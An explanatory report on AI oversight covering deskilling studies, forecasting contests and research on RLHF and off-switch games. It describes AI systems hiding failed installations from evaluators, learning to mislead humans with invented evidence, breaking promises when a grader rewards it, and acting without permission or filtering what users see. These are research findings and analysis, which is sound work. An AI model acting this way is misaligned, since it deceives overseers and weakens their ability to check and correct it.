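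AI systems can also produce their own training data. By Blackwell's standard, text that a model writes from what it already knows contains no new information about the world, since anyone with the model could have generated it. It can still help with computation. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself learns which positions are good, even though this was already implied by the rules. This works because the rules determine who won. Proof checkers and software tests provide similar feedback in mathematics and programming. There is no comparable test for advice on a marriage or foreign policy, and a model that trains on its own unchecked opinions may become more confident in its mistakes. The gap can therefore be expected to widen fastest where a machine can check the answers.

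### Skills that people lose

The gap would also widen if people came to know less. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

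Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The fall in the detection rate may still have causes other than lost skill. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which lowers the rate, and included more men, which raises it. The result held after adjusting for age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations, and reports no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians. Doctors also found about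 as many advanced adenomas per examination in the second period as in the first, which is somewhat reassuring because these growths matter most.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), didn't find the effect. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better or worse than their first.

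The two studies could both be right. The Norwegian figures are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have been less watchful on days without AI because they had got used to the marks on the screen. If so, they lost attention more than skill, which is a less permanent problem but would still affect the patients examined on those days.

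*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether using AI keeps people from learning new skills. In the experiment, 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

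The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think people working alone learned to find errors by making more mistakes and fixing them. The result matters for oversight because supervising an AI programmer requires finding errors more than writing code. However, the result comes from a single quiz taken minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what people would know a month later.

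How people used the assistant seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. The four who handed over all the work averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Two people had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

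Two other studies fit this pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again, and those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 members of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Members whose records had stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they also appeared on elite contest rosters. It mainly attributes this exception to contests that forbid AI, which select for people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising.

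None of this measures what is happening to the workforce as a whole. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because experiments can test what people have learned but involve few people, while companies' usage records cover millions but don't test learning. The evidence justifies concern about beginners who delegate everything, but it is thin for experts and doesn't show that people in general are getting worse at their work.

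### Limits on data and prediction

Human text will run short if training keeps growing at its present rate. If developers keep multiplying compute by five each year and split the increase evenly between larger models and more text, the amount of text would grow 125 times in six years. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would become about 4,100 trillion. That is some 380,000 words, or about four novels, for every person now alive, and most people will never publish that much. Developers can turn to video, sensor records and data that models generate, but these don't replace everything that people write about. For example, more video of traffic won't teach a model contract law.

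Additional data also improves the answer to any one question by less and less. Suppose that 10% of a machine part fails each year. An engineer with 100 records can estimate that rate with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of records, so it is about 0.3 points with 10,000 records and 0.03 with a million. An AI with a million records has a hundred times as much data as an engineer with 10,000, but the difference between their estimates will hardly ever affect the decision to replace the part.

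Extra data eventually stops helping with questions that people can already answer, but it still helps with rare events. If a drug harms one patient in 100,000, a doctor who has read the records of 10,000 patients who took it has probably never seen a case, while an AI that has read ten million has seen about a hundred. The AI can therefore help answer questions about the harm that the doctor couldn't have known to ask.

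No observer can predict chaotic systems such as the atmosphere far ahead, because small errors in measurement keep growing. Suppose an error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size. That takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the forecast is useful for 20 days. Each thousandfold improvement in sensor precision would add another 20 days. An AI with far better instruments than its user would therefore predict further ahead, but only by weeks.

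### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that in relatively few real-world tasks are human limitations severe enough for AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess. Chess rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at. In many other areas, they argue, what remains is "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no amount of skill removes, and trained people are already close to that limit. They also think the proper comparison is with people who use AI tools, since humans have always extended their abilities with technology. Their concrete prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. (They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

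Forecasting suits this purpose because events eventually show who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in points per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
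| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The lead grew for most of a year and then almost disappeared. The last figure is so small that it could easily be due to chance. People still had the best individual results in summer 2026, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The result also depends greatly on the choice of AI, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

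Other comparisons have produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, an AI came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in late August, with the summer contest still under way, a bot was first, a person was second and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the company that built the bot that came third in spring.

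Level scores don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't pull clearly ahead. If they are right, the bots should now stop improving at about the human level. The small change between spring and summer 2026 could fit either a plateau or continued progress, and a few more seasons should show which it is.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people. A 2010 study found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues, which suggests that little predictable variation remained. Alexander replies that leagues design sport to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and that forecasters on Metaculus already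 remove about three times as much uncertainty from their questions as the markets did from football games.

Alexander then roughly estimates how much better than people an AI could get, based on past advances in forecasting and chess. If a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would, by this estimate, give it between 54% and 62%. Alexander admits these are guesses, but even 62% would be a modest improvement compared with the growth in data and computing power that might produce it.

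Four percentage points would rarely matter to the farmer deciding whether to harvest, but they matter more to someone who makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. A trader who wins 54% of a thousand even bets of £100 ends up £8,000 ahead, so a small advantage could be worth a lot to an investment fund or an insurer. Forecasting contests also test people and bots only on questions that somebody has already thought to ask. Alexander suggests that a better forecaster would be better at spotting a risk nobody had written a question about, such as a pandemic a year before it starts, and an AI could be far ahead of people at that while its Metaculus scores stayed level with theirs.

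## What happens when people reward work they can only partly see?

Forecasts can eventually be graded fairly, because events show who was right. Most other work can't be graded this way, so developers train AI systems on an evaluator's judgement of it, and the evaluator has often seen only part of what the AI did. For instance, a user who gives a thumbs-up to a research summary usually hasn't opened the web pages behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under these conditions, RLHF teaches an AI to do work that looks good to the evaluator, whether or not it is good.

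### A model of the evaluator

In the model, a state is everything that matters at one moment, such as which programs are on a computer and which commands the AI has run. A run s is a sequence of states, and G(s) is the value the evaluator would put on that run after seeing all of it. The AI sees the states, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and different runs can produce the same log.

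The evaluator therefore has to guess. Write B(s | o) for the probability the evaluator gives to run s after reading log o. The log is then worth, on average,

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

When the evaluator compares two logs, the probability of preferring o to o′ is

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])),

where β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. With β = 1, logs of equal value each win half the time, and a log that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time.

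RLHF uses this formula in reverse, to infer values from preferences. If evaluators prefer one run to another 88% of the time, the algorithm infers that the first run's value is higher by 2. That inference is correct when evaluators see everything, but when they see only logs, the algorithm assigns each run V(o), the value it appears to have. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J be the average true value of the runs a policy produces, and J_obs their average apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, standard RLHF picks the policy with the highest J_obs.

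### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics chips. The driver always installs, which adds 1 to the reward. A working CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages, so a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log, while a success still shows up. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so a hidden one subtracts 6.

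If the log has no line about CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the driver or it tried, failed and hid the error. Let q be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. With q = 0.5, and an installation that works half the time, the options compare as follows:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
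| tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to attempt the task and leave any errors visible, but RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The evaluator values a log with no CUDA line at 1 − 6q, where q is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. Hiding errors earns more reward when 1 − 6q > −4, or q < 5/6, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that such a log hides a failure rates it above a log that shows one.

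If a hidden failure is penalized by r more than a visible one, the threshold becomes 5/(5 + r). An evaluator who considers hidden failures twice as bad (r = 5) needs to be only 50% suspicious to remove the incentive to hide failures, and one who considers them ten times as bad (r = 45) needs to be only 10% suspicious. Strong disapproval therefore helps, but only in proportion to how often the evaluator suspects a hidden failure.

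A suspicion of 50% may be reasonable when training starts. But once the assistant hides every failure, a silent log always means a failure, so q should be 1. An evaluator who knew this would value the policy correctly. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. However, silent logs all look the same, so someone has to check the computer to find out what happened, because reading more logs won't reveal it.

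### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. Hiding errors in the example above is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5.

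A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, meaning the evaluator underrates the assistant less but the assistant does worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% suspicious of silent logs. The assistant ought to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which the evaluator values at 1 − 6 × 0.9 = −4.4. An open attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because even an open failure looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

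Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 applies when each state always produces the same observation. If a policy maximises J_obs but isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't maximise J_obs. By the equation above, the first policy's higher J_obs and lower J mean that its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

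This argument holds whatever the AI wants or believes. A training process that tried both commands at random and reinforced whichever got better ratings would settle on the one that hides errors. When Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated assistants on a simulated evaluator's choices, the switch from hiding to openness came exactly where the formula puts it. In an assistance game, where the AI and the person share the same goal, the AI may also have reason to interfere with what the person sees, but here the ratings alone are enough to cause the hiding.

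Sometimes no level of suspicion in the evaluator leads RLHF to the best action. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library, and the default settings log only errors. A success is worth 5 and a failure −1. The assistant can also ask for a long log, which records success but annoys the evaluator, reducing the value of a success to 4. If the installation works half the time, installing quietly is best, with an average value of 2, compared with 1.5 for the long log and 0 for skipping the job. But a skipped job and a quiet success leave identical logs. If the evaluator gives more than a 30% chance to quiet success when seeing such a log, skipping looks best, because it always leaves a log that could mean success and never shows an error. Below 30%, the long log looks best, so in neither case does RLHF lead the assistant to install quietly.

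The model assumes an idealized evaluator, one person with fixed values who weighs every possibility and makes only random mistakes. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do at least as badly. But the model understates what developers can check, since they can run a program or inspect a computer as well as read a log. The theorem also doesn't predict how large the loss will be. In the CUDA example, the loss from hiding errors is only 0.5 of the 3.5 available.

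### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF assumes evaluators see everything. If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could interpret the ratings accordingly. In the NumPy example, suppose an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log means success gives it a value of 4.5. Other comparisons show that doing nothing is worth 0. If x is the value of success, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, so x = 5, which is correct. An AI trained on the corrected values would install NumPy quietly.

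The same correction can fail in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error, so the ratings can show only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely. If the true value of success is 10 either way, the ratings will be the same as if it were 0 with errors visible and 20 with errors hidden. An AI that learned the second pair of values would hide errors, and more ratings of the same kind would never correct it.

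Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undetermined. In their notation, the matrix B turns the values of runs into the apparent values of logs, and Γ turns the values of single states into the values of runs. If the rater's beliefs are known and ratings are unlimited, the ratings determine the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision, and an element of the set ker B ∩ im Γ. This set contains every change in the values of runs that could arise from some way of valuing states (im Γ) and would leave the apparent values of all logs unchanged (ker B). In the NumPy example, the set contains only zero, so the ratings leave no ambiguity. In the CUDA example, it contains changes large enough to reverse the decision.

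In four tests on these examples, the correction found the best policy three times, and standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the ambiguity could have led the AI to a worse policy. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the true values, which is reassuring because nobody would know those beliefs exactly.

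In practice, nobody can list an evaluator's probability for every sequence of events on a computer, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs by features the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program is correct. A run's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it, but the evaluator's rating is based on the features the run seems to have. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat their praise as praise for grasping.

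This version also covers gaps in knowledge and computation. An evaluator may see every line of a mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. In the model, that mistake is equivalent to one caused by a missing log entry.

An AI can infer what an evaluator values from their ratings if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator values correctness at 8 and tidiness at 2, but believes that every tidy program is correct and every untidy one is wrong. The ratings then show only that the two features are worth 10 together, and an AI might conclude that tidiness alone is worth 10. A rating of one program that the evaluator recognises as correct but untidy would show how much each feature is worth. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no such ambiguity.

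Developers don't know an evaluator's full list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list is enough if the resulting model is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They propose experiments that take this list from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already include most of the concepts people use. The proposal assumes that someone can work out how those representations correspond to a particular evaluator's beliefs. Another approach is to improve what evaluators see before they rate anything, for example by having two AI systems debate the answer.

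### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people than at being right. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

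For each task, people then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, although the passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with one reward based on judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot-comparison site.

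| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more correct. After the model was trained on task judgements, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change can't be due to different questions. People didn't make less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

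The reading model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The later programs were more tangled and had fewer obvious errors, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

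Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers, and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. With this reward, the models gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's approval of wrong outputs rose far less than under the original rewards. Because the training method was otherwise the same, the flawed reward probably caused the misleading answers.

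The experiment is weaker evidence about where flawed rewards come from. The programming reward was an automatic check that a program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate evaluators who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The check agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reading reward had no time limit. The study therefore shows that a plausible but imperfect reward can produce a model that misleads hurried people, but not that hurry caused the reward's flaws. Its models are also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger model might have become more accurate instead of more persuasive.

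### Learning what the grader wants

An AI's learned habit of suppressing one kind of error message may do no harm when it uses other software, but an AI that works out what its grader can see, and acts accordingly, could find what the grader misses even in new situations. Lang and colleagues' theorem applies equally to both cases, since it concerns only which behaviour gets the reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of AI in four snapshots of the o3 model, taken at different points in one training run. OpenAI had trained these versions to be capable but had not given them safety training, so they differ from the released model. The grader was the automated process that scored the model's work.

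A model that aims at reward and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second copy 30%, the 50-point difference would measure how much the model favoured the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers kept these claims out of the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

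Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the choice was between two of the other three, the snapshots' choices changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. This time the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a second honesty test,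 where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the difference was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

The late snapshot already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This effect is useful where a grader can reliably recognise honesty, but it makes it harder to infer from a test how a model will behave elsewhere, because a model that keeps promises when it thinks honesty is rewarded may break them when it thinks nobody is checking.

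The trend was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less consistent on two other main sets of tasks. The invented documents might also have favoured one side in a way the researchers didn't notice. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of another model they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the user-pleasing version preferred users to the grader. Apart from the test with the regulatory reports, the work concentrated on coding tasks, which developers use heavily in reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversation.

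### Does a better-informed agent cost its principal more?

Some economists and AI researchers disagree about how much a principal loses when the agent knows more. Economists usually measure this loss by the agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to hire it because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

Suppose a job is worth 150 to an owner and costs a contractor either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. If the owner offers 60, the contractor accepts half the time, and the owner gains 45 on average. If the owner offers 100, the contractor always accepts and the owner gains 50. The owner therefore offers 100, and the contractor earns an average rent, or pay above cost, of 20. If a more skilled contractor could do the job for 20 less in either case, the owner would offer 80 and gain 70. The average rent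 would still be 20, so the owner would get all the benefit of the extra skill.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a general argument of this kind in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a response to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano had predicted that AI systems would become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, and that people would gradually lose control as these measures drifted away from what they wanted. Hanson replied that this would require enormous losses from delegation, and that nothing in the large literature on principals and agents suggests that smarter agents cause such losses. Agents in its standard models are perfectly rational, yet the rents they gain are usually modest. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off choosing among more capable advisers.

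Christiano answered that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that when the principal reasons less well than the agent, the difference should act like missing information and cause similar losses. Hanson countered that only some kinds of missing information cause trouble, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort, and that existing models in which the principal is less rational than the agent don't show huge rents. But economists have written very few such models. An extensive search, with advice from several contract theorists, found two papers.

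The assumption matters because a rational principal can always refuse the deal. In the example above, the owner knows what the job is worth and so never loses by hiring. If the owner instead relied on the contractor's estimate of 150 when the job was worth only 70, the owner would pay 100 and lose 30. The evaluators in Wen's experiment were closer to this second owner. Modest rents in models where principals understand their own position are therefore weak evidence that rents will be modest when people don't know what they have missed.

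Christiano also denied that the prediction depends on unusually high rents. People might grow richer in absolute terms while AI systems, collecting ordinary rents, came to hold most of the influence over the future. On this view, the young monarch's difficulty begins when a neighbouring kingdom gets cleverer advisers. To keep up, the monarch must leave more and more decisions to advisers whose reasons are too complicated to follow. Hanson reasonably asked for a concrete model in which both kingdoms end up worse off.

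Competition could also keep rents down. Copying an AI is cheap, so a principal could choose among many and hire the one that will work for the least. However, Hanson's list of things that make agents harder to manage includes easy coordination between agents and information that is hidden from other agents as well as from the principal. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, since each can predict what the others will do. If only AI systems can follow the work, the principal may only be able to ask another copy about it.

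## Should an AI that knows more than its user still let the user stop it?

People who can't judge an AI's work can still switch the AI off, provided it doesn't stop them. An AI can have a reason to stop them even if it has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same goes for almost any other task. Researchers have therefore tried to work out when an AI whose goal is to satisfy its user's preferences would let the user decide whether to switch it off. The answer depends heavily on whether the AI or the user knows more.

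### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows U and makes no mistakes, so they allow the action only when it would do good.

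Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is +10 and a 30% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. In general, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off. The robot waits because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks, so it doesn't have to value obedience.

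The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5. If the person also makes mistakes, waiting may be worse than acting. Let p be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting 10(p − e), so waiting is better only if e < 1 − p. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should therefore defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 70% sure should defer to a person who errs 10% of the time, but a robot that is 95% sure should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

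They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and C the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decision depends more strongly on U. A developer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

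The basic result assumes that the robot and the person share a goal and that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. The second assumption fails whenever the AI has read a file or a sensor that its user hasn't.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues drop that assumption in their version of the game. The AI and the user still share a goal and reason perfectly, but each sees only part of the situation. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant writes code that turns out to be either legacy or modern, and only the assistant can tell which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

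| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits for permission, a user with version 1.0 faces an equal chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse and get 0. A user with version 2.0 faces an equal chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so they agree. The average over both kinds of user is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

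The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The average payoff from legacy code is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the code is modern, users with version 1.0 refuse it and users with version 2.0 accept it, so the average payoff is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall average is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies beats it. The improvement comes entirely from users with version 1.0, who would otherwise refuse working legacy code because they can't distinguish it from modern code that crashes their computers.

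So an assistant may bypass a perfectly rational user whose goal it shares, and the user is better off on average. The user would do better still if the assistant could send one message saying which kind of code it had written. The user could then accept the +3 and the +5 and refuse the rest, which would raise the average to 8/4 = 2, and the assistant would wait for permission every time. The argument for acting without permission therefore depends on the user being unable to learn what the assistant knows. In this example the user is missing only one bit of information, but an agent that has read thousands of files could know far more than the user has time to hear.

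### Better-informed users and less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI whose observations add nothing to the user's can always let the user decide without making the expected outcome worse, and that it never needs to wait for the user if the user's observations add nothing to its own. Both results hold even if neither the AI nor the user knows the whole situation.

It would be natural to conclude that an AI defers more as its user learns more, but this isn't always true. In a variation on the game, the user's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

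| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. The user agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the user can see the whole number, always waiting gives an average payoff of 7/6, but the AI can raise this to 4/3 by running type A code without asking. When the AI does ask, the user knows that the code is type B and needs to refuse only on version 1.0. A user who saw only the first digit would benefit less from knowing this, because they couldn't tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, and refusing both to avoid the −5 on 1.0 would also give up the +3 on 1.1.

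The question therefore acts as a message, and better information can change which message is most useful. More information never lowers the value of the best joint strategy, a finding that extends Blackwell's result to two cooperating parties. But it can make the AI wait less often, and so can giving the AI less information.

Limited communication can also make an AI less likely to wait for the user's decision. If the AI can send enough different messages to describe everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. But in the full version of their paper, Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message to a limited set takes the AI from always waiting to almost never doing so. A developer who adds a short risk label to an approval prompt therefore can't assume that the AI will ask more often. Nobody has shown how common such cases are outside constructed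 examples.

These effects also occur when the user ignores what the AI's questions imply. Such a user can even end up worse off after learning more, so an AI that shares the user's goal may have a reason to keep the user less informed.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied when this happens. The off-switch games above are simple assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a goal but have different information. An AI interferes with observations if it gives the person a less informative view than they would have had under another action with otherwise identical effects.

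An assistant may interfere with what a user sees because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions to choose one to install, but only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information or can send as many messages as it likes.

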